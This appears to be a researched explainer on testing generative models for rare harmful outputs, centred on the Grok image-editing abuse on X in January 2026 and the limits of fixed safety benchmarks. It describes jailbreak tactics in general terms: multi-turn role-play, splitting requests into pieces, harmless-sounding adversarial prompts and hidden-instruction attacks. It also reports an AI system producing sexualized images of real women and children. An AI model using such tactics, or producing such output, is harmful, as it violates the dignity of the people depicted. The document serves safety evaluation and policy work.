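# The long tail of adversarial inputs: testing generative models for platform-specific harms

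## What is the long tail of adversarial inputs?

A generative model produces text, images, audio or video in response to an input, which may be a typed prompt, an uploaded picture, a file or a whole conversation. Companies build these models into platforms such as chat assistants, image editors, search engines and companion apps, each with its own features, users, rules and audience. An adversarial input is any input that leads a model to produce harmful output, whether or not the input's author intended that. A few kinds are common and well known. The long tail consists of the many other kinds that are individually rare but matter collectively.

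To prevent such output, developers train the model to refuse certain requests and add filters that screen its inputs and outputs. They mostly test these safeguards in two ways. A fixed benchmark is a set of test inputs and a scoring rule that stay the same from model to model, so that anyone can compare the scores. Red teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a system fail. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna et al., 2024) traces the practice to American military simulations of the 1960s. It compares benchmarks to the standing checks that programmers run on every new version of their software, and red teaming to the hunt for new bugs. AI laboratories use both staff and outside specialists as red teamers before a release. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), these exercises stop as soon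 as harmful content appears, so they don't show what anyone could have done with it.

Testers also need a harm taxonomy, a structured list of the kinds of harm a system might cause, such as sexual content or violence. Verma and colleagues list eight published taxonomies and advise practitioners to add categories for their own field, such as investment advice that a financial assistant should not give. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts that a grader (a person or another model) judges to have produced harmful output. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two such rates are comparable only if the testers had the same sort of attacks in mind, judged success validly and counted tries in the same way. The way tries are counted can change the rate by itself. If a prompt yields a harmful answer one time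 in 100, a tester who tries it once has a 1% chance of success, while a tester who tries it fifty times and counts any hit as a success has a chance of about 40%.

### Three things called "the tail"

Writers on rare failures use "tail" to mean at least three different things, and a test that covers one may not cover the others.

A request can be rare in use, meaning that few people on a platform ever send it. The prevalence of a kind of request is its share of all real requests. In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) ran automatic graders over de-identified ChatGPT conversations and counted the answers that broke the rules. With GPT-5.4, harassment appeared in 63.4 of every 100,000 answers and self-harm content in 3.7. These figures combine how often people asked for such content with how often the model produced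 it. The paper's method is to replay the openings of real conversations with an unreleased model. This makes the test realistic, but it can still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a little under a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million.

A request can also be rare in the test set even if people send it often. Williams and colleagues compared the ChatGPT rates with results on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test made of real prompts that had already caused misbehavior. For extremism, the unsafe share on that test was 0.0% for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In live traffic, the rate of extremist answers was 0.1 per 100,000 with GPT-5 and 4.6 with GPT-5.4. Rates this low rest on few cases, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. The test showed no rise, either because it lacked the prompts that drew out these answers or because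 the model failed on them too rarely for a test of that size to detect.

Some of this mismatch is intended. Google's developer guide, *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, recommends that ordinary test sets reflect the traffic a product will receive and that adversarial sets focus on what is likely to go wrong. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) warns that its 1,250 prompt-response pairs, which cover four categories of harm at four levels of severity, do not estimate how prevalent harm is in natural traffic. The frequency of each kind of request in such a set depends on what its designers wanted to cover.

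A harmful answer can also be rare for a given input, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The same request submitted twice can get two different replies, and a model that refuses 9,999 times may comply on the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines an input's elicitation probability as the chance that submitting it once produces a behavior the tester cares about, such as a harmful output.

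Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They put 313 openly harmful requests from a public benchmark to five fairly small open models, without disguising them, and compared each model's most likely answer to each request with 10,000 sampled answers. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, while at least one of its 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

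Checking 10,000 answers per request gives an automatic grader 10,000 chances to be wrong. A grader that misjudged one harmless answer in 10,000 would, through those errors alone, flag about 63% of requests as having produced something harmful. The grader must have erred less often than that on Olmo's answers, since Olmo's figure was only 17.9%. For the other models, the count alone does not show how much is grader error, and Angell and colleagues list the fallibility of graders among their limitations.

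They also had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, with no attempt at trickery, and found that the estimated chance of a harmful answer changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case it went from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. So two people who ask for the same thing in slightly different words may face very different odds, and a test of one wording is weak evidence about the other.

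### Putting the pieces into one formula

Frequency of use and elicitation probability both bear on how much harm a service does. One formula shows how:

expected harm = N × Σ q(x) p(x) s(x)

N is the number of requests the platform receives over some period, such as a day, and Σ means the sum over every possible input x. For each input, q(x) is the frequency, the share of requests that consist of exactly that input. The term p(x) is the elicitation probability, and s(x) is the severity, a number for how bad the outcome is when the harmful output appears.

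Rarity in test sets has no term of its own because a test set affects which values of p can be measured, not how much harm occurs. In its simplest form, an attack success rate is p averaged over the inputs that the testers chose. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, also includes s. Its score, which it also calls expected harm, is the share of test queries that a model complies with, multiplied by the average severity of what it then produces. The score leaves out N and q, so it describes a model under test and not a service in use.

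Suppose that a service handles a billion requests a day and that one request in a million ends in a particular failure. The failure then happens about 1,000 times a day. The same one in a million can come about in quite different ways:

| How the failure arises | Share of requests, q | Elicitation probability, p | Chance that one try reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request that almost nobody sends and that always fails | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 100% |
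| An occasional request that fails now and then | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| An everyday request that hardly ever fails | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% |

Each row comes to 1,000 failures a day. The request that always fails is hard to find only because testers have to think of it; a single try then reveals the failure. The everyday request is probably in every test set already, but testers miss the failure because they don't repeat the request tens of thousands of times.

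An expected number is an average, which may be the wrong measure for the gravest harms. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues give a smaller example in which a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce one such output a day on average. They equate this with the chance of at least one harmful output a day, but that chance is about 63%. (The two are nearly equal only when the expected number is well below one.) Where a single occurrence would be a disaster, a developer needs to know the chance of at least one, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. They compute it by multiplying together the chances that each query passes without harm and subtracting the result from 1.

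Severity is the hardest term to assign a value. *LLM Harms* (2025) compares an AI medical adviser that gives fatal advice once with the many students who use ChatGPT for their homework and learn less. The formula puts both harms on a single scale, so someone has to decide how many students' lost learning is as severe as one death, and readers can't see that decision in the total.

A grader also can't judge severity from the output alone. *FUSE* scores the text itself, with up to 25 points each for completeness, ease of execution, availability of materials and how far it goes beyond public sources. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) also rates how likely the advice is to harm the particular person who receives it. Its scale gives the top mark to advice that tells someone with no income to take on major debt. The same advice might do little harm to someone with savings. In the formula, s should therefore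 include both the likelihood and the severity of the output's consequences.

### Rare on one platform, common on another

Of the four terms, q depends most directly on the platform. A kind of request might make up 1 in 100,000 requests on a general assistant and 1 in 10 on a photo-editing site. If the model, elicitation probability and severity are the same, the expected harm of this kind per request is 10,000 times as high on the photo site. A benchmark of 1,000 prompts drawn at random from the assistant's traffic would have a 99% chance of containing no such requests. A developer could therefore report a perfect score on it and have no evidence about how the model handles a tenth of the photo site's requests.

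Real platforms differ this much in how people use them. CivitAI is a site where people share image-generating models and the pictures they make with them. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites a count by Palmini and colleagues in which images classed as "not safe for work" rose from 56% of the site's images in October 2023 to 73% in April 2024. In the figures from Williams and colleagues, disallowed sexual content made up about 0.1% of GPT-5.4's answers on ChatGPT. The comparison is loose, because the CivitAI figure counts pictures that people chose to post, many of which harm nobody, while the ChatGPT figure counts only answers that broke OpenAI's rules. Still, a tester who used ChatGPT's traffic as a guide to CivitAI would misdirect their effort.

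The same input can also mean different things on different platforms. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studies threads on the message board 4chan where people ask others for "nudification", the production of fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs. The researchers used a language model to identify these requests and instructed it that a post with an innocuous photo and little or no text is usually such a request. That is a working rule for sorting posts, not a measured share. In a family photo app, the same photo and text would more likely be a request to fix the lighting.

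Even careful estimates of a tail depend on which prompts a model is assumed to receive. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often prompts push twelve models into consuming extreme amounts of computing resources, and the probabilities varied substantially with the assumed stream of prompts. A rate such as one in a million is therefore incomplete without a description of the prompts it covers.

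### Inputs that look harmless

With some adversarial inputs, the user openly asks for something forbidden or visibly tries to trick the model. Others are implicitly adversarial, meaning they look harmless but still lead to harmful output. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) ran a public competition to collect such prompts for image generators. Their paper, *Adversarial Nibbler*, gives the example of a "sleeping horse in ketchup", which an image model can turn into what looks like a dead horse in blood. No word in the prompt is violent, so a filter that searches prompts for violent words would miss it.

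An input's appearance does not always show what its author wants. The competitors were trying to get a gory picture, but a child who wanted a silly one could type the same words. Conversely, the photo posted to 4chan looks innocent to anyone who has not read the thread, but its sender knows what he is asking for. Google uses the term more broadly, for any seemingly harmless query that touches on a sensitive subject such as health, finance or religion.

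### What to test, and when to stop

Nobody can try every input, so a developer has to choose what to test. The formula suggests starting where q, p and s are jointly large on the relevant platform. This is hard because the developer learns q from records of use, which do not exist before launch, and learns p only by testing.

Developers also need to know when they have tested enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that this can partly be calculated. A modest benchmark with no failures is good evidence against harms above a certain rate, but no fixed benchmark of feasible size can provide such evidence for rarer harms, at least if the trials are roughly independent. Jones and colleagues report that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once, a tester would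 need about three million requests drawn at random from the platform's real traffic, and a grader that recognized the failure.

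## What happened when Grok's image editing opened on X?

In the first days of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women and some children into sexualized pictures. Grok posted the results publicly. Two outside estimates put the number of sexualized images at 1.8 million and 3 million in less than two weeks.

The company xAI develops Grok and X Corp. runs X; the two have been sister companies since March 2025. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), describes three ways to reach the chatbot. A user can mention the @Grok account in a thread on X, and the account replies in that thread, publicly by default. A user can also open a private chat window inside X, or use the standalone Grok app or website. In both cases, other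 people see the output only if the user shares a link to it.

### From the first edits to the surge

Grok could already edit images before December 2025. According to the same findings, xAI let the @Grok account make images from text in March 2025 and edit existing pictures about a month later. In July it introduced Grok Imagine, a new image model that was better at keeping the face in the original photograph recognizable. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a product review by a nonprofit that rates technology for families, cites a New York Times reporter's claim that people were already using Grok to make sexualized pictures of real people in June or July.

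On December 23–24, according to a Canadian investigation, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. The button took users to the standalone Grok website, where they could edit the picture and then download it or post it on X. The Independent dates the feature to December 29, but the Canadian date is probably more accurate because both companies made written submissions to the investigation. The companies told the investigators that they became aware of the non-consensual images on December 28. That day, the @Grok account posted an apology for a picture of two young girls in sexualized clothing.

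The big increase came three days later, on December 31, when Elon Musk, who founded xAI, shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), used data from a company that collects posts on X to count the images the @Grok account published. It found 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times as many.

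The new button alone can't explain much of that jump. It was already available for most of the nine quieter days, and it sent people to the standalone website, whereas the count covers pictures that Grok's account posted on X. Musk's picture is a more likely trigger. But news coverage was growing and users were copying each other at the same time, and a count of images can't separate these causes.

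Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a separate count by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who followed the account for 24 hours and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. TechSpot dates her count to January 5–6 and reports a combined 79 an hour for the other leading sites for such content.

### The restrictions, and what they left open

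X first limited image creation through the @Grok account to paying users. Conger and colleagues date this to January 8, while Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, gives January 9 and says the limit covered only some image features. On January 14, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. DW reports that X also promised to block some images of this kind by location.

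By then the abuse on X had already fallen. The nonprofit AI Forensics had found people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis, in about half of the account's images from around the new year. Its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) puts the share for January 13–14 below 10%, which the organization takes as a sign of new safeguards. X announced the technical block only on January 14, so much of the fall probably came before the block, unless X had switched it on earlier without saying so. The limit to paying users may have changed who was requesting images, and the trend may have been fading anyway.

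The restrictions on the @Grok account did not extend to the standalone app and website. Conger and colleagues reported on January 22 that both still let users generate sexual content in private. AI Forensics found that images made there could be far more explicit than those on X and could show full nudity and sexual acts. Testers at Common Sense Media, using a free account on January 15, could still get revealing deepfakes from Grok relatively easily.

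Which version of Grok does worse depends on the harm. Common Sense Media, which tested the app, the website and the @Grok account between November 2025 and January 2026, judged the account on X more tolerant of stereotypes, abuse and conspiracy theories than the app. A tester who has checked one version therefore still has to check the others.

### How many images, and of what?

Three groups examined large numbers of the account's images. All three used AI models to sort them, and they counted different things:

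| Who counted | Images examined | Dates of the images | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, first report | 20,000 | December 25 – January 1 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, at random | December 29 – January 8 | Anyone in a sexual pose or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similar; images showing sexual fluids | 65% |
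| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | January 1 – 7 | Women in sexual images | at least 41% |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a British nonprofit that studies online abuse. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports CCDH's findings that 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images were sexualized and that 101 of those appeared to show children. CCDH then applied these shares to all the images Grok had posted in the period, about 4.6 million. The resulting estimates, 3,002,712 sexualized images and 23,338 appearing to show children, are much less exact than they look.

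The error from sampling is easy to work out. If a share p of a random sample of n images has some property, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.65 and n = 20,000, the margin of error is 0.66 percentage points, or about 30,000 of the 4.6 million images. The New York Times total of 1.8 million is 1.2 million lower than CCDH's, a difference about 40 times the margin. Random sampling error therefore can't explain the gap.

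Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from whom each group counted. The Independent reports that almost two million of CCDH's three million images showed women, and the Times counted only women. CCDH's period also began two days earlier and covered about 4.6 million images, against the Times's 4.4 million. Scaling two million down by that ratio gives about 1.9 million, assuming the share was similar on the extra days. The remaining difference of about 100,000 is small enough to come from different rules for what counts as sexual, especially since the Times called its own estimate conservative.

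The figure for children is much less certain. It rests on 101 images, so sampling error alone allows anything from about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the first AI Forensics report, found that 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, in any kind of clothing. Bouchaud then checked that group by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of his sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%. His images come mostly from earlier days, and his category was narrower than CCDH's, so neither figure refutes the other. But the number of children depends heavily on how apparent age is judged, and a classifier that wrongly flagged one image in 200 could produce a share as large as CCDH's with no real cases. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says CCDH used an AI tool to sort the images, while a CCDH spokesperson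 quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* calls the sample "manually reviewed". Both could be true if people checked the tool's results.

As Engadget points out, CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its total of three million mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures that Grok made from text alone. It would also include a picture of a man in swimming trunks that he had requested himself. Some later accounts are therefore wrong to describe all three million as non-consensual deepfakes.

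In another respect the totals are too low, because they leave out everything people made in private. xAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had no reliable way to break down the harmful images made with the standalone product. The counts also can't be used to calculate an elicitation probability, because they leave out the requests that Grok refused or ignored.

### What the product contributed

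Software for producing fake nudes existed long before Grok, but a user normally has to find it, get a photograph, upload it and then decide whether to show anyone the result. On X, the photographs were already there, and a user could ask Grok to edit one by replying to the post. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok and found that 95.3% were replies. Of those replies, 97.5% were under a post that someone else had written. These figures cover every use of the account, including ordinary questions, and about a quarter or more of the posts asked for an image. Still, they show that people normally used Grok by calling it into someone else's thread.

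Public figures appeared in 6% of Bouchaud's images, and he concludes that the rest mostly showed regular users or minor influencers. A filter that recognized celebrities would therefore have blocked few of these images.

A request could be a single line. X Corp. and xAI told the Canadian investigators that "adversarial users" had deliberately got around the safeguards by using innocent-sounding words. Some users probably did, and such inputs would be implicitly adversarial, but circumvention can't be the whole explanation. Bouchaud found that words openly asking for clothes to be removed or a bikini to be added were very common in the image requests. Grok also complied with several requests whose wording made their sexual or degrading purpose plain.

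Because the @Grok account replied in the thread, the picture appeared under the victim's own post, where she and her followers would see it. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who demanded the deletion of a sexualized image of herself and wrote that she had never given permission. Removal was slow and incomplete. According to Engadget, CCDH found that 29% of the sexualized images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on January 15, and that an image could remain available at its direct URL after its post was gone.

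Users also learned what to ask for from public replies. Anyone reading a thread could see the request and the resulting picture, then copy the wording under another photograph. Bouchaud describes threads where a teenager posted her own picture and asked Grok for something harmless, and other users then asked for degrading or sexual versions of it. The evidence that imitation drove the overall surge is circumstantial, consisting of threads like these and the surge's timing after Musk's post.

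In the formula for expected harm, easy access to photographs, one-line requests and imitation raised the number of requests, N, and the share of them that were abusive, q. The public replies raised the severity, s. The elicitation probability, p, may not have changed, because Grok Imagine had been in use since July. A tester who tried the same edits in August and again in January might have got the same attack success rate both times, even though the number of images on X grew fourteenfold in between. Outsiders can't confirm this because they don't know whether xAI altered the model or its filters during those months.

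### What xAI had published about its tests

AI developers usually publish a system card or model card describing a new model's safety tests when they release it. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one, although the company said it had run internal evaluations. xAI published cards for later models. The one closest to the events is its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated November 17, about five weeks before the "Edit Image" button appeared.

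The main test in that card used several thousand requests that broke xAI's rules, in six languages, each sent as a single message. A second model judged whether Grok had helped. Grok 4.1 answered 5% or 7% of the requests, depending on the version. xAI also tried standard templates for getting around refusals, and ran two public benchmarks, AgentHarm and AgentDojo, for models that carry out tasks with software tools. AgentHarm consists of openly malicious tasks, and AgentDojo tests whether hidden instructions can hijack the model.

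xAI also tested the filters that screen requests before they reach the model. The card lists child sexual abuse material among the subjects these filters cover, but it gives filter results only for biology and chemistry. The filter missed 3% of the forbidden biology requests, and 20% when the requests included an attempt to trick it. The card contains no results for generating or editing images.

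Part of the reason is that these cards cover the language model, and a different model makes the pictures. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published three months after the surge, lists text as the model's only output and describes tools on X and the Grok website that let it generate images with Grok Imagine. xAI reports that the fraction of forbidden requests the model complied with in its main chat test was 0.00, rounded to two decimals. It also gave an early version to outside testers, who focused on catastrophic risk. The card again reports no results for images. A reader could take the 0.00 as a result for Grok as people use it, but the test did not cover the image tools that had caused the scandal.

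The published documents don't show whether xAI tested image editing before launching it. A company can run tests that it doesn't publish, and the companies' claim that users got around their safeguards implies that some safeguards existed. The Canadian regulator concluded, in *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), that xAI had launched the tool without proper safeguards or enough thought about privacy harms. That finding concerns the protections in place and doesn't establish which tests came before them. Perhaps nobody at xAI tried editing a stranger's photograph in a public thread, or perhaps someone did and reported the result, and the company launched the feature anyway.

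The case also does not show that better testing before launch would have prevented the surge. The companies say they knew about the images on December 28, but X let non-paying users keep editing images through the @Grok account until January 8 or 9.

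## Why do fixed safety benchmarks miss platform-specific abuse?

Testers who run a fixed benchmark usually send each model the same single messages, outside any product. Abuse on a platform depends on context that this procedure leaves out, such as what the user said earlier, which buttons the product offers and who sees the result. xAI's main chat test for Grok 4.1 worked this way, so it could not show what would happen when people edited strangers' photographs in public threads.

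In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and counted how many have these limits. They sorted the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative trends, so a difference of a few benchmarks means little.

### Prompts written for known harms

Yu and colleagues used the Rumsfeld matrix, a grid from risk management, to see which risks the benchmarks test. The matrix sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them.

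| Kind of risk | What the benchmarks do | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | Test predefined harms with preset triggers, such as a fixed list of hostile prompts | 170 |
| Known but not fully understood | Search for new instances of known risks | 33 |
| Documented in other research but seldom tested as a safety risk | Test, for example, how a model copes with data unlike its training data | 5 |
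| Unforeseen | Use open-ended tests that can turn up behavior nobody predicted | 2 |

About 81% of the benchmarks can reveal only the kinds of failure that somebody anticipated. A designer might take "sexual content" from a harm taxonomy and write 200 requests for explicit stories, without thinking of a request to alter a stranger's photograph. The benchmark would then include the category but miss the abuse that happened on X.

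Even prompts with the same label can serve different purposes. Yu and colleagues cite work by Ghosh and colleagues in which prompts labeled "violent wrongdoing" split into distinct groups, including practical planning and fictional role-play. A storytelling app and a general assistant would need different test prompts from that category. In the same work, some harmless-looking prompts drew harmful answers and fell into the same groups as known unsafe ones.

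Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) specify which risks they do and don't cover. Without that information, a company can't tell whether a good score is relevant to the feature it is about to launch.

Abuse can also grow large on a platform before anyone there knows to test for it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring method that Anthropic uses on its Claude models. After each answer, the model receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation, including the kind of harm involved and how urgently a person should review it. Since June 2026, this has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. This finding isn't a comparison with benchmarks, but benchmark designers are unlikely to have written prompts for a pattern that the company had not noticed.

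Preset prompts are still the right tool for checking that a known failure stays fixed, which programmers call regression testing. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* argues that teams without standing tests catch problems only after release, and that fixing one failure then creates others. A few hundred requests to undress adults in photographs would have made a sensible regression test for any image editor after January 2026, but before then the test would have helped only if someone had thought to write it.

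### One message at a time

In 143 of the 210 benchmarks (68%), each test is a single message and reply. Real users can rephrase a request after a refusal, or spread it over several messages that each look harmless. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective article by Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), adds that a refusal can give an attacker a hint about what to try next.

Two researchers at Cisco, a networking company, compared the two kinds of test on 15 commercial models. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, sent each model 2,006 single-message prompts, or 30,090 in all. They also ran 1,456 conversations containing 6,986 attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. These are the attack success rates for some of the models, rounded to whole percentages:

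| Model | Single messages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off (xAI) | 34% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on (xAI) | 24% | 43% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34% | 8% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 64% | 29% |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 65% | 31% |

The ranking changed a great deal between single messages and conversations. GPT-5.4 looked much safer than Nova 2 Lite on single messages, but in conversations Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of all 15 models, about a third of GPT-5.4's.

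The number of messages alone can't explain the Amazon results. An attacker who may send ten messages can always send one and stop, so a longer conversation can't make a competent attacker less successful at the same task. The tests also differed in tactics. Many of the single messages used ready-made manipulations, such as impersonation, while the conversations used gradual strategies, such as role-play or splitting a request into pieces. The Nova models may be more vulnerable to the ready-made manipulations than to the gradual strategies.

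The counting also differed, because the conversation figures are shares of attacks, not of conversations. Each conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average, so the share of conversations in which something went wrong may be higher than the figures in the table. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a single-message score can't substitute for a conversation score, but weaker evidence of how much danger the extra messages add.

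Sampling error is too small to explain the largest gaps. GPT-5.4's rate rose by 22 percentage points to 25%. Each model had about 97 conversations, so if each conversation counts as only one independent trial, the 95% margin of error on that 25% is about 9 points.

Conley and Chang's test included nearly 7,000 attacks, but it can still leave a company knowing very little about the harm it most needs to prevent. They typically made five attacks per model in each category of harm, and warn that this is too few for stable conclusions about a model in one category. Suppose that a dating app cares mostly about one category and that all five attacks in it failed. The true success rate could still be as high as 45%, since five independent attacks at that rate would all fail about 5% of the time.

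Cisco's results also call for caution because the company sells an AI security product, AI Defense, and gains if customers conclude that the models themselves are not safe enough. The researchers also chose some prompts because they tended to succeed, and say that the rates don't estimate how often such failures happen in real use. Newer models have come out since the study, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which the blogger thezvi reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The percentages may no longer describe the models people use, but the reason to test conversations separately doesn't depend on them.

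### The model without the product

Testers usually send benchmark prompts straight to the model. On a platform, the model also has standing instructions from the company, filters, tools, an audience, and perhaps a memory of earlier conversations. For example, according to thezvi, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A benchmark run on the underlying model would give both products the same score, even though they respond differently to some of the most dangerous requests.

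Conley and Chang also tested models without a product's instructions or filters. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang says that the protective layers around a model reduce the risk without eliminating it. But other parts of a product can increase it. Grok could put a sexualized picture under a woman's own post on X, which a language model alone can't do. A bare model's score can therefore overstate or understate the risk on the platform that uses it.

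Fixed benchmarks can also miss problems with memory. Kasneci and Kasneci, who offer a framework but no new measurements, warn that a system may store misleading or malicious content from one session and later treat it as legitimate knowledge. Testers who start every prompt in an empty conversation will never see this happen.

The gap between test and product is especially wide for agents, models that can act through tools, such as by sending emails or editing files. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) examined 40 agent safety benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. Only five ran the agent with real tools in an isolated copy of a computer system or on live websites. Most of the others used simplified test environments, and 26 of the 40 gave the agent only a fixed, limited set of tools. Reported rates of unsafe behavior were higher on the more realistic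 benchmarks than on less realistic ones that tested similar risks. Realism may not fully explain the difference, since the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and scoring.

Simplified tests are faster to run. ToolEmu, one of the 40, uses a language model to imitate the responses of real tools. According to Li and colleagues, testing a situation this way takes about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in a real test environment. However, reviewers judged only 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu reported to be realistic. That may be acceptable for a first search, as long as testers then check the failures in the real product.

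Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four of these benchmarks, including AgentHarm and AgentDojo, the two that xAI reported for Grok 4.1. The benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed no better than chance. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no overall agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), while four unrelated rankings would average 0.25. If all these benchmarks measured one underlying quality called safety, they would have ranked the models in a similar order.

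That doesn't mean the benchmarks are broken, since they test different behaviors. AgentHarm uses openly malicious tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent use hidden instructions, and ODCV-Bench tests whether a model breaks rules to meet a target. A model can do well on one and badly on another. With only twelve models, the analysis could also have missed a modest amount of agreement. Still, if a company's agent reads customers' emails, a good AgentHarm score would tell the company little about how well it resists hidden instructions.

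### One configuration

Companies can also run the same model in different settings. A common one is reasoning, where the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. In Conley and Chang's comparison, turning reasoning on cut the success rate of attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast from 88% to 43% in conversations, but only from 34% to 24% on single messages. A platform might leave reasoning off because it is slower or costs more, and users might never know which setting they had.

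Cisco says it knows of no public benchmark or model card that captures an effect of this size. xAI's card for the related Grok 4.1 reported results for two versions separately, but the two differed only slightly in its single-message chat test. If a setting mainly affects longer conversations, reporting its results separately won't reveal much unless the test includes those conversations.

Testing every configuration quickly becomes impractical. A platform with reasoning on or off, four levels of filtering, three sets of standing instructions, and memory on or off has 48 configurations. Sending Conley and Chang's 2,006 single messages to each would produce 96,288 answers to grade, not counting any tests of longer conversations. Another company would have different filters and instructions, so it couldn't use the results to compare models.

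The best argument for testing a bare model in a standard setting is that the results are easy to compare. Epoch AI, a research organization, examined developers' tests of whether their models could help someone make biological weapons. It said that only benchmarks, which it defined narrowly as automatically graded questions with definite answers, allow easy numerical comparison over time and across laboratories. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests for this risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in the model cards it studied.

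More realistic tests are also harder to interpret. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, says that moving from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds many more sources of variation. If a platform's failure rate doubles after an update, the cause could be the model, a filter, a change to the interface or a different mix of users. A fixed benchmark removes most of these possibilities, which makes it useful for choosing which model to build on, but the company still has to test the system it builds with that model.

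### Pass or fail

A benchmark usually reduces each answer to a pass or a failure. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%) rely on pass/fail rates as their main or only measure. By that measure, a model that answers 1% of forbidden requests, always with usable instructions for a serious crime, scores better than one that answers 2%, always with a mild insult.

Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks grade the severity of harm, and 14 of those justify their grades in a principled way, for example by drawing on earlier research or an industry standard. The justification matters when anyone averages the grades. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that produces four trivial outputs graded 1 and one disastrous output graded 5 averages 1.8, while a model that produces five outputs graded 2 averages 2.0 and looks worse. Whether it is worse depends on how much more harm a 5 represents than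 a 2.

How harmful an output is also depends on what happens to it. A fixed scoring rule would give the same grade to a sexualized picture that stays in a private window and one that appears in a public thread under the victim's post. A benchmark's average score also doesn't reflect how often people on a given platform make each kind of request.

Few benchmarks link their scores to real-world consequences. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score may not halve people's exposure to harm, because nobody has established how the two are related. They cite as an exception MEDFAIR, a medical AI benchmark that links its fairness scores to established measures of clinical performance.

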